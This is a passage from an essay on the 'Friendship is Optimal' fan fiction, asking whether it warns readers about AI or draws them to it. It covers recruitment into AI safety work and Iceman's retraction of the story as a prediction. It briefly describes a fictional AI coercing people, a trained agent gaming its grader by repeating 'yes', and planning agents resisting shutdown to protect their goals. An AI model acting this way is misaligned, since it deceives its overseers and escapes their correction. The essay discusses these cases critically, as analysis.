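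Fan fiction can also be hard to recommend to readers who don't already know or care about its fictional world. In the August thread, someone asked how a batch of recommended fan stories compared with published books. The member who had posted them thought that two were as good as typical published fiction, but found others harder to judge because people who get attached to a fictional world want more of it. The member said that readers without that attachment had better options elsewhere. The member had also noted how much prior knowledge most of the stories required. Chatoyance's novel would need a note saying that it requires knowledge of both the cartoon and Iceman's story.

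Pony fans seem to have remembered the novel better, since they named it to Ponyfeather Publishing as one of the stories that mattered most to the setting.

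## Whether the stories warn readers about AI or attract them to it

The commenter who suggested introducing people to AI risk with "Friendship is Optimal" was treating it as cautionary fiction. Cautionary fiction must make readers want to avoid the outcome it depicts, and the danger in it must resemble a real one. Many stories meet only one of these conditions. A good vampire novel can make readers want to avoid vampires, which don't exist, while a glamorous film about smokers shows a real danger but makes it attractive.

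In an essay on how fiction changes minds, the novelist Max Harms gives an example that passes both tests. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched "War Games", in which a teenage hacker gets into a military computer and almost starts a world war. Reagan ordered a security review, heard that the problem was much worse than he thought, and his administration tightened its rules on computer security. Harms also suspects that Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles with lasers owed something to a 1940 spy film in which he had played the lead, which would mean the film made him want a weapon like the one it showed.

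### Pony heaven

In *Varieties of Doom*, which splits the fear of AI into seven fears, John David Pressman calls Iceman's novella "nominally a horror story". He thinks that it, too, mainly makes people want "pony heaven", or to merge with Prime Intellect, an all-powerful computer from another novel. The novella is about a machine that maximizes the wrong thing, but much of it is set in a flawed utopia whose residents are happy. Pressman describes this as heaven and hell presented together, and readers can want the heaven and ignore the rest.

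Pressman sees the made-to-order friends as part of the attraction. If a machine painted, composed, governed and gave advice better than anyone alive, and was kind as well, people would still have to live with being inferior to it. They might also end up alone, since their friends might prefer its company. Pressman points out that we barely tolerate human geniuses, and mostly because they work somewhere else. CelestAI could keep every pony company by itself, but the ponies would probably resent being around something better than them all day. So it makes them friends of roughly their own ability, and they forget about the comparison.

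Pressman thinks this would probably work, but doesn't make it sound very nice. The friends are full people with as much moral worth as the emigrants, yet everyone a pony meets is "CelestAI in disguise". It's hard to see how both can be true. If Butterscotch is a person, David has a real friend, though CelestAI designed her for him. If she is CelestAI in disguise, he is alone with CelestAI and doesn't know it. The cure for inferiority works equally well in both cases, because it only requires David not to think about which is true.

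Pressman also blames Iceman and other rationalist writers for teaching people to expect either heaven or hell from AI. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, so a future that leaves out even one important part of them could be worthless. In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander wrote that humanity is about to lift something to heaven, either Moloch, his name for destructive competition, or something on our side. Iceman described what winning would look like. Pressman sums up the resulting plan as living off "CelestAI neetbux", meaning welfare payments from a superintelligence, and inventing ever more elaborate games with its help.

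The outcomes between extinction and Equestria get left out. Pressman's example is what happened to horses. The United States had about 26.5 million of them around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, so roughly a quarter remained a century after cars and tractors replaced them. The same proportional drop would return the American population to its 1906 level. That would be dreadful to live through, but a reader who has learned to watch for extinction or Equestria might not see it coming. Pressman considers something like this more likely than either, and puts the chance of a classic paperclip maximizer below 1%.

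All this is one well-read insider's impression. Pressman didn't ask readers what they wanted before and after reading Iceman's story, and doesn't quote any of them. A commenter on a forum that mocks rationalists similarly thought Iceman meant to show a singularity gone subtly wrong but attracted readers who preferred it to real life. The commenter thought this happened because Iceman posted the story on a pony site as well as on LessWrong.

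*YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* on TV Tropes says that some people needed to be told the story was horror. This is also an impression, and it doesn't specify how many people missed the horror. It does suggest that other readers recognized it, since someone had to explain it. So did the poster in the *Friendship is Optimal* thread who took the story as a lesson in getting an AI's goal very slightly wrong.

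Pressman criticizes this attraction but may also feel it. Later in the essay, Pressman puts satisfying values "through friendship and ponies" in the same broad category as Yudkowsky's idea of a good future, in which conscious beings care about each other and have fun. Someone who took Iceman's story purely as a warning would be unlikely to group CelestAI's goal with that future.

### Fiction as recruitment

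A reader can want to live in the stories' pony paradise and still worry about AI, and wanting it may even add to the worry. Someone who expects AI to bring either paradise or extinction has a much stronger reason to work on AI safety than someone who expects something like a better search engine. So a story could fail as a warning and still draw readers into AI safety work.

The best-known claim that Iceman's story recruited readers is in Noosphere89's notes, which describe an influx from the story and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. The notes credit this claim to a conversation between the users TurnTrout and JDP. JDP is Pressman, so the claims that the story attracts readers and that it recruits them come partly from the same person and shouldn't count as independent observations.

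Noosphere89 was also being critical, arguing in the notes that so many people got their picture of AI from fiction that most of LessWrong's writing about AI doom is "essentially worthless". One user replied that the claim about fiction's role was clearly false. Another, a self-described "doomer", said they had deliberately avoided reading the Harry Potter novel. Noosphere89 then claimed only that a lot of people on LessWrong had probably arrived through the two stories. Even if this much weaker claim is true, it doesn't tell us whether those people were right to worry.

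Harms has better evidence. He names three AI researchers, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász, who have cited the Harry Potter novel as central to their getting involved in reducing extinction risk. Turner is TurnTrout, so at least one participant in that conversation had experienced the effect himself. Several people in AI safety have also told Harms that his own novel "Crystal Society" alerted them to the danger. In the comments, a reader says that Harms's trilogy was a major reason for their concern and led them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work.

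Another commenter remembers a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. People there were looking for questions that would split the group in half, and the first that did was "Are you here because of HPMOR?", meaning the Harry Potter novel. It's the nearest thing to a head count, but it covered only people who liked the workshops enough to come back, and they were there for rationality rather than specifically for AI. Harms doubts that the novel mattered more than Yudkowsky's essays. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, and hasn't noticed a clear pattern in what other people tell him.

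None of this testimony is about the Optimalverse, and what Harms reports about the Harry Potter novel doesn't necessarily apply to Iceman's story or Chatoyance's. That novel is about a boy who investigates magic. If it led people to AI safety, it did so because they admired its way of thinking and then looked up its author, who happened to be worried about AI. A story can recruit readers this way without warning them about anything. Iceman's story would have to recruit differently, because an AI is part of its plot.

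At least one person came to the fiction from LessWrong, rather than the other way around. In *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, under the mock announcement about CelestAI, a LessWrong user credits the comment with finally getting them to read "Friendship is Optimal". This user was already on the site discussing a story about an AI catastrophe, so reading "Friendship is Optimal" was not what drew them there.

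Harms also gives general reasons to expect fiction to persuade. People will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, and they don't argue with a character as they would with an essayist. They also tend to find a detailed account more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to be true. Harms admits that fiction can spread false ideas just as well for the same reasons. He once confidently told someone at a party that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World, because he had read a novel in which it didn't.

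### Iceman takes it back

In 2023 Iceman retracted "Friendship is Optimal" as a prediction about AI. The systems that companies had built were language models, which learn by predicting text. They had picked up a good deal about human values from what people write. Unlike CelestAI, they had no utility function and were not agents pursuing goals in the world.

The last point matters most for the plot, because Hanna has to define "human" and "coercion" in her program before CelestAI understands anything, and everyone is then stuck with her definitions. When Lars complains that CelestAI has coerced him, it understands what he means, but its goal uses Hanna's definition, not his. A language model learns such concepts early, so its makers could in principle tell it to avoid coercion by pointing to the concept of coercion it has already learned, which Hanna couldn't do.

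*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* makes a similar case about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It argues that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person, in a form that people could read and check. It doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about the good outcomes. The difference between recognizing good outcomes and caring about them is important because CelestAI is also very good at telling what people value, and it uses this skill to get them drunk. Still, being able to ask an AI for what you mean prevents one kind of mistake, the kind Hanna made.

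Iceman had been moving towards the retraction for some time. He was a long-time donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and he came to think that its predictions had failed. He wrote that MIRI had expected AIs to have utility functions and to rapidly improve themselves, and had spent a decade on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. But the systems that worked were neural networks, which didn't seem to him likely to suddenly surpass human ability or to turn on their makers once they were strong enough.

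The user jimrandomh answered that Iceman had forgotten when these things were supposed to happen. Runaway self-improvement couldn't start before AIs could develop their own code without close help from a skilled programmer, jimrandomh argued, and they couldn't do that yet. So its absence so far was very weak evidence against it. This seems right, although anyone who predicts runaway self-improvement still needs some reason to expect it.

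Iceman wanted a stricter standard of evidence in general. He borrowed it from computer security, where people who report a flaw often have to show a working attack before anyone takes them seriously. By this standard, a novella doesn't count as evidence, and that includes his own. Others objected that people in security don't wait that long. One pointed out that cryptographers were already holding a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was factoring 15 into 3 × 5.

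A more recent complaint is that the whole case for AI doom has this problem. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for offering parables where readers might expect evidence. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats a story as proof, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because people also write stories about dangers they have other reasons to believe in.

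Pressman calls Iceman's retraction premature, but agrees with a lot of it. He accepts that language models understand what people mean well before they become superintelligent, which contradicts what Bostrom expected in 2014. He worries about developers combining such a model with a planner, a program that searches through long sequences of actions for the ones that best achieve a goal. Even if the model is kind, the planner is neither kind nor unkind, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well on the stated goal but that nobody wanted. An agent that plans far ahead also has reasons to protect its goal and avoid being switched off, so it could start behaving like CelestAI even if it works differently inside.

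Iceman's claim that real systems aren't agents has held up poorly, since people now routinely use language models as agents that complete long software tasks by themselves. His claim about utility functions has held up better, although a trained agent can still end up optimizing for its score. Pressman describes one that would repeat the word "yes" because this made the model grading it answer "yes" too.

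The story passes this test in part. A capable agent that does what its training rewarded, and not quite what its makers meant, is a real concern, and Iceman was writing about it before he changed his mind. But nobody has built an AI by writing "friendship and ponies" into a utility function, and it doesn't look as if anyone will. TV Tropes takes roughly the same view, noting that AI hasn't developed as it does in the story, though worry about it has spread to governments. Harms thinks almost no stories about AI fit the technology people now use.

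### How much of this applies to Síofra

Pressman and Iceman are both talking about Iceman's novella, and their arguments carry over to "Caelum est Conterrens" to different degrees.

Pressman's argument probably applies fairly well to Chatoyance's novel. If pony heaven is what attracts readers, a novel that dwells on life after uploading gives them more of it and spends less time on the programming mistake that was supposed to worry them. But Chatoyance put "terrifying" in the title, and the opening chapters frightened several of their first readers. Spending longer in heaven also gives readers more chance to notice what's wrong with it. Which effect is stronger depends on the reader, and there is no testimony from anyone who finished the novel and then either took up AI safety or wished for a PonyPad.

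Iceman's retraction applies less well to Chatoyance's novel, because it's mainly about how CelestAI works internally, which Síofra never needs to know. What happens to her in the early chapters requires only a machine that talks well, remembers her and is always available. Language models can do that, so this part of the novel has become more realistic since Chatoyance wrote it, even as Iceman retracted the theory behind it. Uploading has not become more realistic in the same way, so a reader could reasonably take the kitchen full of instant noodles as a warning and the emigration as fantasy.

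Iceman's comments on AI companionship suggest that he didn't write his story as simple horror. When a LessWrong user proposed stopping AI romance companies from taking on new customers, and asked whether AI partners were good for people, Iceman replied "Compared to what alternative?" He said that many men were already suffering, an argument that David, a character in his story, could have made.

Chatoyance's novel also warns about nuclear power. TV Tropes lists it among her stories with anti-nuclear messages because it describes the 2011 Fukushima accident as a disaster "that would murder people for hundreds of years". That is a wild exaggeration, and it appears in the background of a story about something else, where Harms thinks readers are most likely to miss false ideas. Readers who do notice it may wonder how far to trust Chatoyance about the AI.
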